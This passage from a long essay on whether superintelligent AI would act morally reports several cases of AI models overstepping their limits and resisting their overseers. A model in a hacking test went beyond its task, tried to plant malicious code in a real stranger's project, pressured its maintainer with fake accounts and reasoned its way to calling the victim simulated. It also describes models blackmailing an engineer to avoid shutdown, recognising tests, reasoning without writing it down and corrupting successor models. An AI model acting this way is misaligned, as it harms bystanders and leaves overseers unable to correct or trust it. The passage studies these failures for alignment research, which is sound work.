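If being responsive includes being moved to help, the hypothesis supports the fourth premise directly, and Dung's distinction between reasoning and wanting doesn't answer it. Experiments would then be needed to find out whether the two develop together in machines.

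### Judging a new goal by the old one

Dung expects a machine to keep a bad goal mainly because it would have no motive to change it. Häggström explains how this would work with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. It might make a trillion if it keeps its present goal but hardly any if it switches, so it doesn't switch.

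On this account, the machine is intelligent enough to think about its goals. Häggström expects that a superintelligence would sometimes do so, but doubts that this would often lead it to change them. Similarly, a person considering a drug that would make her stop loving her children can understand exactly what it does, and even believe that she would be content afterwards, but she judges the idea as someone who loves her children.

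Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip machine and reads its code. The stronger AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it can find unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine obeys, the stronger AI will build and look after a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. Switching goals would lead to more paperclips than refusing, so the machine rewrites its goal.

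This exception offers little support for Adelstein, since a threat makes the machine change its goal, not a recognition that ecosystems matter. An AI that wanted to destroy ecosystems could make the same threat. Häggström adds that the machine might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice that some people favour partly because it would make an agent immune to this kind of blackmail.

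The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond its narrow view and use a more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and that its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

Häggström later admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which someone like Adelstein doubts. He lists three conditions under which the doubt would be justified: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but thinks we should give it some probability, which lowers the risk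 from superintelligence without removing it.

Another difficulty is that people do change their deepest goals. An ambitious banker may give away her money and become a nun. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives that nobody gives up, such as the drives for food and oxygen. This isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers have starved to death for a cause, and it would be odd to say that they ultimately wanted food.

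Häggström has a better explanation of human flexibility, which is that people don't clearly know their final goals, if they have any. They try one aim after another until something feels right, and other people can easily influence them. He thinks a machine with a rigid goal would be less confused than people, and he compares it to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But if human flexibility comes from having no clear final goal, a machine would be rigid only if it had one.

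An AI's goals might also be neither fixed nor certain to become moral. Following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's goal changing over time until it settles. It could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on what is truly moral if the Tall Order is right. It could also settle on one of a limited number of goals, much as reasoning leads to one of many centres in Chappell's spider web. Developers would then have to work out which of those goals are good and start the AI with a goal close to one of them.

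### Does a moral judgement have to motivate?

Some philosophers think the last part of the Tall Order is true because of what moral judgements are. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. On this view, it would be very strange for someone to say "I know I ought to help, but I have no inclination to". Externalists think such a person is possible, because the motivation comes from something else, such as caring about others.

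If internalism is true, the fourth premise seems to follow. A superintelligence would know the moral truth, so it would judge that it ought not to kill everyone and would therefore be motivated not to. Dung thinks the premises are reasonably popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 41% of those who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, 45% externalism, and 17% gave another answer.

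The argument needs both internalism, which 41% of these specialists accepted, and moral realism, which about 65% accepted. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists. The specialists could be wrong about either view, but most of them do not hold both.

Many internalists also defend a weaker claim than the argument requires. Some say that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others say that stronger motives can override moral ones, so a machine with a slight inclination not to kill people might still kill them if it had a much stronger inclination to make paperclips.

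Dung argues that even the strongest version of internalism doesn't help to show that a system that understood morality would act on it. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but don't care about it. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who publishes excellent papers and gives her friends wise advice, but feels no urge to do what she recommends. Internalists usually accept that someone like this could exist, but deny that she is really making moral judgements. When she says that stealing is wrong, she might only mean that it is what other people call "wrong", or she might not fully grasp the concept.

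The same goes for a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for this, but implies that the machine's statement wouldn't have been a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

Internalism mostly moves the problem in Adelstein's argument to an earlier premise. If a real moral judgement always comes with motivation, the fourth premise is safe. But the third premise then requires that general ability bring moral judgements that motivate, and good answers to moral questions are not enough to show that it does. If good answers are enough to count as moral understanding, the third premise is easier to defend, but the fourth becomes doubtful again.

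An internalist might object that if the amoralist professor lacks a concept, she seems to have a gap in her understanding, and a superintelligence shouldn't have such gaps. Dung replies that on internalist accounts, her judgements don't count as moral judgements because they don't motivate her, and that this has nothing to do with intelligence. This seems right about accounts that define moral judgement by its effects on motivation. It is less clearly right about philosophers who think that a rational person who fully grasps why suffering is bad will be moved by it, since they think the motivation results from the understanding. But that is a claim about how minds work, and analysing the word "judgement" isn't enough to show that it is true of machines.

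### Do trained systems have fixed goals?

According to Dung, undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. For example, perhaps nothing can become good at diplomacy without caring about people for their own sake. But the success of con artists suggests that one can learn a lot about handling people without caring about them in this way.

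This standard seems slightly too narrow. Suppose moral understanding always caused an agent to adopt good goals. Then a superintelligence that understood morality couldn't keep a bad goal for long, even though it hadn't needed good goals to become intelligent. Dung dismisses this possibility because he thinks a system's existing goals determine what can motivate it. So his argument depends on whether AI systems have final goals that their own reasoning doesn't change.

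His evidence that they do comes from reinforcement learning. He argues that for nearly any reward, training can produce a system that is excellent at earning it. Even a large and sophisticated model can learn to maximise the score in a simple video game. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles forever, with great skill, because this earned more points than playing properly. The reward is like a final goal and the skill is like intelligence, and developers can apparently combine them however they like.

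Dung lists several limits to this argument. Training doesn't work well if rewards come too rarely. Nobody knows whether every kind of reward could teach a system to handle the whole range of complex real-world problems. If only some kinds could, that would restrict which goals a superintelligence could have. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to systems that learn in other ways, such as by imitating examples. Some philosophers doubt that such systems have goals at all.

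A larger difficulty is that a system may not end up wanting its reward. Adelstein points out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to care about many other things. Similarly, reward in training shapes a system's behaviour, but the system won't necessarily pursue reward in new situations.

Dung avoids some of this trouble by using "goal" in a thin sense, in which saying that a system has a goal only describes a pattern in its behaviour. But this sense is too weak to support Häggström's argument, in which a paperclip machine consults its goal when deciding whether to change it. If an AI's "goal" is only a summary of what it tends to do, the AI may have nothing to consult, and a good moral argument might change its behaviour as easily as anything else does.

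Language models may not have one final goal that they protect from revision. They first learn to predict a wide variety of human writing, and further training then makes them helpful. Nobody has shown that this process gives them such a goal. If they have none, Häggström's reason for expecting a machine to resist moral argument doesn't apply to them. But they would also have less protection against bad arguments, so a system that stopped pursuing paperclips after reading Parfit might start again if a user persuaded it to.

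Agents might become more single-minded as they become more capable, since an agent that keeps changing its aims is bad at long projects. But an agent can stick to a project for months because someone asked it to, without valuing the project for its own sake.

### When a model's answers and actions disagree

Researchers can now partly test whether AI systems act on their moral judgements, because language models both answer moral questions and carry out long tasks. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from an accident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was assessing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

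According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking by Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

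Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation without internet access. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Starting from each version of the summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer instead.

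With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But the additions made no difference to what it did when it carried on with the task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. (Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing a harmful action as continuing.) When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25. The direct prohibition therefore changed the model's behaviour far more than the information about who would get hurt, which isn't what one would expect from a system moved by its own moral judgement.

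Mythos 5 wasn't the only model with this problem. Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in situations where they also said it would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

In many runs that continued the attack, the model's written reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people. When it did, the model often concluded that the target was part of the simulation. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that these models knew they were doing wrong and didn't care. In the models' answers, Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly bad argument that the target was simulated, and none that it was real. One was that the maintainer must be a planted character because they used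 AI coding tools, although plenty of real programmers use them.

In one of the bad arguments, Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned that responsible designers would never send it to attack an uninvolved stranger, so the target couldn't be one. It correctly understood that such an attack would be wrong, but used this as evidence that it was doing nothing wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues call the general pattern "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that lets the model finish its task, though they admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect. Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents, along with a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

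Adelstein could fairly reply that a system whose answers contradict its actions isn't fully rational, and that better reasoners would be more consistent. But a system can become consistent by changing its answers instead of its actions, for example by convincing itself that the victim isn't real. Being more capable doesn't seem to be enough either, since Mythos 5 gave these bad justifications more often than less capable models from the same company.

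Newer models did better, at least on the surface. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
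| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Models also behaved very differently when Anthropic replayed the incident. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13% of runs.

A low score doesn't always indicate good motives. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside their task, which is more encouraging. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their ethics, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models have learned to behave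 better or have become better at recognising a test.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tools' results were fake. It may have attacked because it correctly worked out that nobody would get hurt, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

All of these experiments concern hacking challenges, and a model might behave differently when it gives medical advice or manages a budget. The researchers also had to rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced their behaviour. Nearly all tests of moral judgement in language models have measured their answers to moral questions, but these experiments make it fairly clear that a good answer is weak evidence of what the same model will do in the middle of a difficult task.

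### People expect clever machines to be good

Most people seem to find it natural to infer good motives from intelligence. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In a typical study, people read that experts had found either a machine called OmegaAI or a man called Tom to be extremely intelligent or not at all intelligent. They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the machine or man to be. Across the nine studies, people expected more intelligent machines to be more moral.

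Most of these studies asked about morality in general, so a high rating could have meant that participants expected the machine to know what was right, to care about it, or both. Three of the studies, with 1,080 participants, asked about moral judgement and motivation separately and described intelligence as instrumental rationality, as Bostrom did. Participants still expected a more intelligent agent to be better at moral judgement and more strongly motivated to act morally. In one of the three, reading that an agent had suddenly become much more intelligent raised participants' expectations of its moral motivation more when the agent was an AI than when it was a human.

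In several of the studies, participants who read about a more intelligent AI also expected it to be more dangerous, so they weren't simply impressed by its intelligence. But they knew almost nothing else about OmegaAI, so their ratings may have been little more than guesses based on the one good quality they had heard about.

The guess might be right about the AI systems people use now. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to companies training models to behave well, not to intelligence itself. If so, people who judge a machine's motives by its intelligence will be right only while companies keep doing that training, because they would trust a highly intelligent model just as much if its developer had skipped it.

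## Does it matter whether power or moral understanding comes first?

If a machine's good behaviour depends mostly on how its developers train it, they need to finish that training before the machine becomes too powerful to correct. An intelligence explosion would give them less time. Adelstein still sees an explosion as a reason for hope, because he expects it to produce machines that understand morality.

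### Speed and generality

In Adelstein's account, dangerous AI becomes very generally intelligent in a short time. His conclusion follows from the generality, not the speed. Suppose one machine takes thirty years to surpass people at every kind of reasoning and another takes three months. Both will discover that killing everyone is wrong if good general reasoning reveals it, and otherwise neither will.

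Speed might still be a sign of generality. If a system went from mediocre to superhuman in fifty fields within a few weeks, that would suggest that one underlying ability had improved, since people couldn't have trained fifty separate skills so quickly. But a million automated researchers perhaps could, if they had the data. This reasoning also assumes a jump in all fifty fields, which Adelstein's second premise has to establish.

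Speed matters more because it changes how long the gap between power and moral understanding lasts. Suppose a machine can resist correction once its ability reaches 100 on some scale, but understands morality and acts on it only at 200. If its ability doubles every year, people live alongside a powerful, amoral machine for a year. If its ability doubles every week, that period lasts only a week. The faster explosion is safer, unless a week is long enough for the machine to do something irreversible.

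Now suppose the machine understands morality at 100 and can't resist correction until 200. Its developers have a year to question it, find its mistakes and retrain it in the slow version, but only a week in the fast one. So whether speed helps depends partly on whether power or moral understanding comes first.

### Why people expected power to come first

In the 2000s and 2010s, many people who worried about superintelligence imagined that it would grow from a seed AI, a fairly simple program that could improve its own code. Its programmers would write its goal at the start, when it knew almost nothing about people. After many rounds of improvement it would understand human psychology better than they did, but the original goal would still determine what it did with that knowledge. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm describe a proposal to solve this problem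 by making the AI want what people want before it improves itself beyond human control. They add that it is difficult to specify what people want.

Soares illustrated the difficulty in a 2017 talk with a scene from *Fantasia*, as Matthew Barnett recounts in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Its goal includes filling the cauldron but nothing else Mickey cares about. A cleverer broom might know that Mickey wanted a dry floor, but it would use its cleverness to make more certain that the cauldron was full.

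Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares at MIRI, argued in his essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* that programmers couldn't avoid this by telling the seed AI to adopt better values once it was clever enough to understand them. They would have to turn that instruction into code, and because the seed AI can't yet understand what they mean by "better", they would have to give it a test for recognising good values. If the test is slightly wrong, the AI will improve itself in the wrong direction. A superintelligence could point out the mistake, but the programmers need that advice before one exists. By the time it exists, its goal is to pass their test, even where the test differs from what they meant.

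Barnett also quotes a MIRI research agenda that compares such an AI to people who use contraceptives. They know that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, but this doesn't make them think contraception is wrong. Likewise, an AI could work out exactly what its makers wanted and still not be motivated to do it. The agenda cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for this point.

The value-loading problem is Bostrom's name for the task of giving an AI the right final goals. He argues in the book that programmers can't put this task off until the AI is clever enough to understand their intentions, because by then an AI that judges every proposed change by its existing goals will have a reason to resist new ones. It would also have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of its goals.

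In this older picture, programmers have to fix the machine's goal while it understands little, and by the time it understands more, they can no longer change the goal.

### Would such a machine make sense?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the older picture is incoherent. The nanny is an AI that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, whether they like it or not, because its makers told it to maximise human happiness. Loosemore says most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this, yet the people who tell the story call the machine superintelligent.

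Loosemore thinks the story relies on a hidden assumption that the machine acts on any conclusion it reaches and never considers that its reasoning may have gone wrong. He calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But a superintelligence, he argues, would know that many of its concepts were vague, that its probabilities might be mistaken, and that it had cut its searches short for lack of time. If its engineers told it that the drip was an obvious result of a design error, it would have to take them seriously. Loosemore concludes that a machine built on the doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take as much context as possible into account, in effect making itself safe.

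Defenders of the older picture reply that there is no contradiction. The engineers' protests are excellent evidence of what they meant, and a machine whose goal was to do what its engineers meant would correct itself in response. But a machine whose goal is to maximise happiness as the code measures it can accept that the code fails to capture anyone's intentions and still follow it. It has made no mistake about the world, so knowing that it is fallible gives it no reason to change.

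Loosemore is more persuasive about one of Yudkowsky's examples. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that compares the AI's plans with its programmers' wishes, but feared that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult people before it acts would rewire their brains before consulting them. A rule to ask first does seem to forbid this. But Yudkowsky's example was an AI whose goal was to maximise its programmers' satisfaction, and rewiring their brains would achieve that very well. So it matters a lot whether the safeguard is a rule about how to act or one more quantity to maximise.

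Loosemore also complained that people were worrying about the wrong kind of machine, a logical system with an explicit goal written in one place. He preferred designs in which huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another, so that thousands of weak influences shape each decision and no single error decides the outcome. He said that the only generally intelligent systems in existence, about seven billion people, were of this second kind.

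Modern language models are much closer to a system that weighs many considerations at once than to a logic program with a goal at its centre. Nobody writes a goal into them, and whatever values they have are spread across billions of numbers. Loosemore was right that the route to general AI would look very different from such a logic program. But weighing many considerations at once doesn't make a system safe, since people do it too and have still organised massacres.

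### Language models changed the order

As recently as 2019, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun debated whether anyone could get AI to understand human values, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulations. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself. It wasn't clear how such a system would learn what people care about.

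Language models learn from human writing instead, so they could discuss right and wrong while they were still very bad at most practical work. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that training on human data produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". The seed AI, by contrast, was supposed to become powerful at about the same time as it came to understand people.

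Barnett argues that people at MIRI should therefore have become more optimistic. He agrees that they always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he says they described two hard problems. The first was to write down a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, and the second was to make an AI care about that function.

An AI that merely understood values wouldn't solve the first problem, because it might lie about them or say nothing. But GPT-4 generally gave sensible answers when people asked whether an outcome was good or bad. Barnett thought a later model could be an adequate version of the missing function, which engineers could connect to a more powerful system. He didn't claim this would make the more powerful system care about values.

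Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He considers it straightforward in theory to get something into an AI's predictions, but hard to get it into the AI's preferences. When he wrote about how complicated human wishes are, he meant that an AI's preferences would be very unlikely to match them by luck.

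In another commenter's summary, Barnett's answer to this is that engineers no longer have to hit a small target by luck if they can write a short program that queries a language model about what is good, because the program gives the target's location. A sceptic objected that one could just as easily write a program to phone a random stranger with the same question, and that nobody thinks this would make superintelligence safe.

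But someone else pointed out that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing of the situation, whereas a language model inside the system could follow each step of its thinking. That is a real advantage, but it may not be enough if the powerful system searches for whatever plan the model rates most highly. Suppose the model badly overrates one plan in a million. Someone who shows it ten ordinary plans will almost certainly never see the error. A system that considers a hundred million plans will find about a hundred overrated ones, and it will prefer them because the model rates them too highly.

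Vojta Kovarik, who also commented on the post, takes a view that seems fair to both sides. He thinks current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the remaining problem is to make powerful systems care robustly. Those systems must not end up seeking approval instead, and their concern must survive when they pursue goals much more intensely and for much longer.

Some of this dispute is about what people at MIRI used to believe, which matters less than what language models changed. One MIRI researcher whom Barnett quotes admits that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people at science. This is good news in at least one respect, because developers can now explain what they want in ordinary English to a system too weak to stop them from correcting it, which Bensinger's programmers couldn't do. Yudkowsky thinks a bigger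 change has been for the worse, because the neural networks behind language models are so hard to understand from the inside.

Models learned about morality before becoming very powerful, so a powerful system with no grasp of morality is less likely. This helps Adelstein in one way, but it is little evidence for his argument, because the models' grasp of morality came from people's writing and not from an explosion. An explosion might make the models far more powerful, and it would then matter whether their good behaviour grows along with their ability.

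### Might ability outrun good behaviour?

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that some AI will eventually start to generalise far beyond its training and master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The good behaviour its developers had seen until then would turn out to be shallow and would fail to carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people's brains for problems such as finding food and making simple tools, and people later used those brains to reach the moon. Their abilities extended far beyond the conditions they evolved in, but their tendency to do what natural selection favored didn't, since they now use contraception. Soares expects a similar difference in AI because contact with the world corrects bad reasoning but not bad goals.

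The analogy also supports a more hopeful reading. People stopped maximising their number of descendants, but most still love their children and enjoy their friends' company, as their ancestors presumably did. If developers directly train an AI to care about people, that concern might likewise survive as the AI becomes more capable. Developers can also, to some extent, read an AI's thoughts and stop halfway through training to fix a problem, neither of which was possible for natural selection.

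How simple a goal is may depend on what the system already knows. In another comment on Barnett's post, someone argues that a highly capable model will be able to represent almost anything, so we should ask which of the things it represents training can most simply turn into a goal. A model that already has a detailed concept of human welfare might need only a small change to care about it. But it would also have a detailed concept of what its developers will approve of, and in training the two goals would usually lead to the same action.

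Others doubt that a sharp turn will happen. Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, says that progress has been "extremely smooth". He argues that a new model costs so much, and improves so slowly during training, that it won't suddenly gain a decisive advantage. He concludes that developers can fail many times and learn from their failures. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, also told Transformer that safeguards can improve step by step with the models.

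This describes the past few years well, but it is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, in which AI would do the research and progress might no longer be smooth. Ord's point that each round of improvement has a minimum generation time gives the optimists some support here, because even automated researchers would have to train each new model before using it.

### Which moral training carries over

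Nobody can test what a sharp jump in intelligence would do to a model's behaviour, but researchers can test whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another. In fictional scenarios, models in Anthropic's Claude 4 family sometimes behaved terribly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and hadn't covered situations in which a model uses tools and acts on its own.

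Training a model on thousands of examples of good behaviour in very similar tests reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice worked better. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked best. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

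| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar tests | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with better ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with one twenty-eighth as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

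Training the model to give advice changed what it did when it faced a dilemma of its own. It also did better on a broader set of tests than models trained on near copies of the original tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies can be risky, because it removes the symptom that would have alerted developers while leaving much of the problem in place.

They also had success with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, combined with stories about admirable AIs. This cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. These results somewhat support the idea that moral understanding affects action, because a model that had learned reasons behaved better in unfamiliar situations than one that had only learned what to do.

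It also matters when a model learns the reasons for its values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents explaining their intended values before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Models that had read different documents generalised differently from the same examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two models learned the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie de Meaux. One had first read documents that explained these preferences as pro-American, and it then took more pro-American positions on policy. The other had read that the preferences were about affordability, and it came to favour accessible art and fashion.

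So developers may gain a good deal by teaching understanding first. But the models adopted whichever explanation the researchers supplied, without working out which was better, and presumably they could have adopted a terrible one as easily. This is encouraging for careful developers but doesn't help Adelstein much, since he needs a machine that would find the right values even if its developers had got them wrong.

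Human writing can also teach a model that AIs behave badly, because it includes many stories in which machines turn on their makers. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude fell back on such stories when its safety training didn't cover a situation. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites related work by Tice and colleagues, who found that training models on documents about misbehaving AI made them misbehave more. A model can therefore learn from human writing that blackmail is wrong, but also that an AI in its position would resort to it.

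Even the successful methods left a gap between knowing the constitution and accepting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe themselves. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the original tests.

In a later, less optimistic assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training barely generalised. Their best methods are evidence that moral training can generalise well, though Lindsey's assessment is a reason not to assume that it usually does.

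Neither settles the dispute with Soares, because his worry is about a large rise in ability, and Kutasov and colleagues mostly took a model and changed its situation. They did find that the benefits of the documents survived further reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that training were themselves meant to make the model harmless. A tougher test would give the model training that makes it much better at research or hacking, then check whether it still behaved well. Anthropic has used the methods in its main models since Opus 4.5, and those models have improved in both ability and behaviour. This is encouraging, but each model was only a modest step beyond the last.

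Developers also can't safely test the situation that matters most, in which a model really could seize power, so they have to infer what it would do from milder tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats how far such results carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. Its findings show how hard this is to guess. OpenAI found that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one would expect them to behave better in tests.

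### What speed takes away

Ord says rapid self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, partly because each new model could be a much larger step beyond the last. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. If a company releases a model every four months, each model is twice as capable as the last when ability doubles every four months, but sixteen times as capable when it doubles every month. A safeguard that worked on one model would then have to work despite a far bigger change in the next. Soares's worry is most serious, and Leike's step-by-step approach least useful, when the steps between models are this large.

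Another reason is that a single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. A company that relied on AI to choose training data and write training code would give its current model a great deal of influence over the next one. The current model might have strong reason to use that influence, since a successor with different goals would be less likely to pursue the current model's goals. If people no longer understood the research well enough to check it, they might never find out where the problem began.

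The same mechanism could preserve good values. If the first automated researcher cared about people and was competent at training, it would try to make its successors care too. So in an explosion, a great deal depends on what the first such system is like. It would probably be less wise than the systems it helped to build, and it could pass on a mistake that a later system would have avoided.

Ord adds that AI's abilities would probably outpace safety research, a company's own deliberations and society's ability to respond. A leading company could also get much further ahead. If ability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes its best system about 19% more capable than its rival's, but if ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Other companies' systems would then be little help in restraining it. Ord mentions responses such as limits on how much capability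 may rise each month and compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels.

Monitoring the models may also become harder as they improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Developers who rely on written reasoning to spot bad intentions would have less of it to check as the risks grew.

### What speed might add

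Some AI safety work would also speed up. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models by itself. For all ten, it found fixes that improved the scores of the models without making the models less capable.

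Each of these failures had a benchmark, so Claude could tell whether a fix had worked. Anthropic admits that measuring the success of alignment research more generally is enormously hard, and models have so far been poor at choosing between safety research proposals. During an explosion, automated researchers might quickly fix every failure that has a test but make little progress on the rest.

A fast system could also do a lot of moral thinking in a short time. Adelstein imagines a machine that thinks hundreds of thousands of pages' worth of thoughts in a few minutes. Even a machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person could fit about nineteen years of reflection into a week. If moral understanding comes mainly from thinking, it might arrive very soon after the ability to think well, so the machine might be powerful but morally ignorant for only a short time.

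But the machine would have to spend its time on ethics. A company in a race would probably want its systems to work on the next model instead, and a system that cared only about paperclips would have little reason to spend nineteen years on moral questions. Reflection might also lead a system to bad conclusions if it started from bad values, as Chappell's spider web suggests.

The starting values may not be so bad. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, holds that most current language models are pretty well aligned. Its author considers it a close call whether to trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection or what a median human would want. But the essay still considers alignment unsolved, and the values of one well-liked model don't tell us much about the values of the system that would start an explosion.

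Fast thinking does not directly favour ethics over scheming, since a machine that thought a thousand times faster than a human could do nineteen years of moral philosophy in a week, or nineteen years of plotting. It might favour ethics indirectly, because many ways of gaining power take time in the physical world. Suppose the machine needed people to run its power stations and would take a year to build robots that could replace them. It would then have the equivalent of a thousand years to reconsider before it could do without people. Its developers would have only one year to notice if it had not reconsidered.
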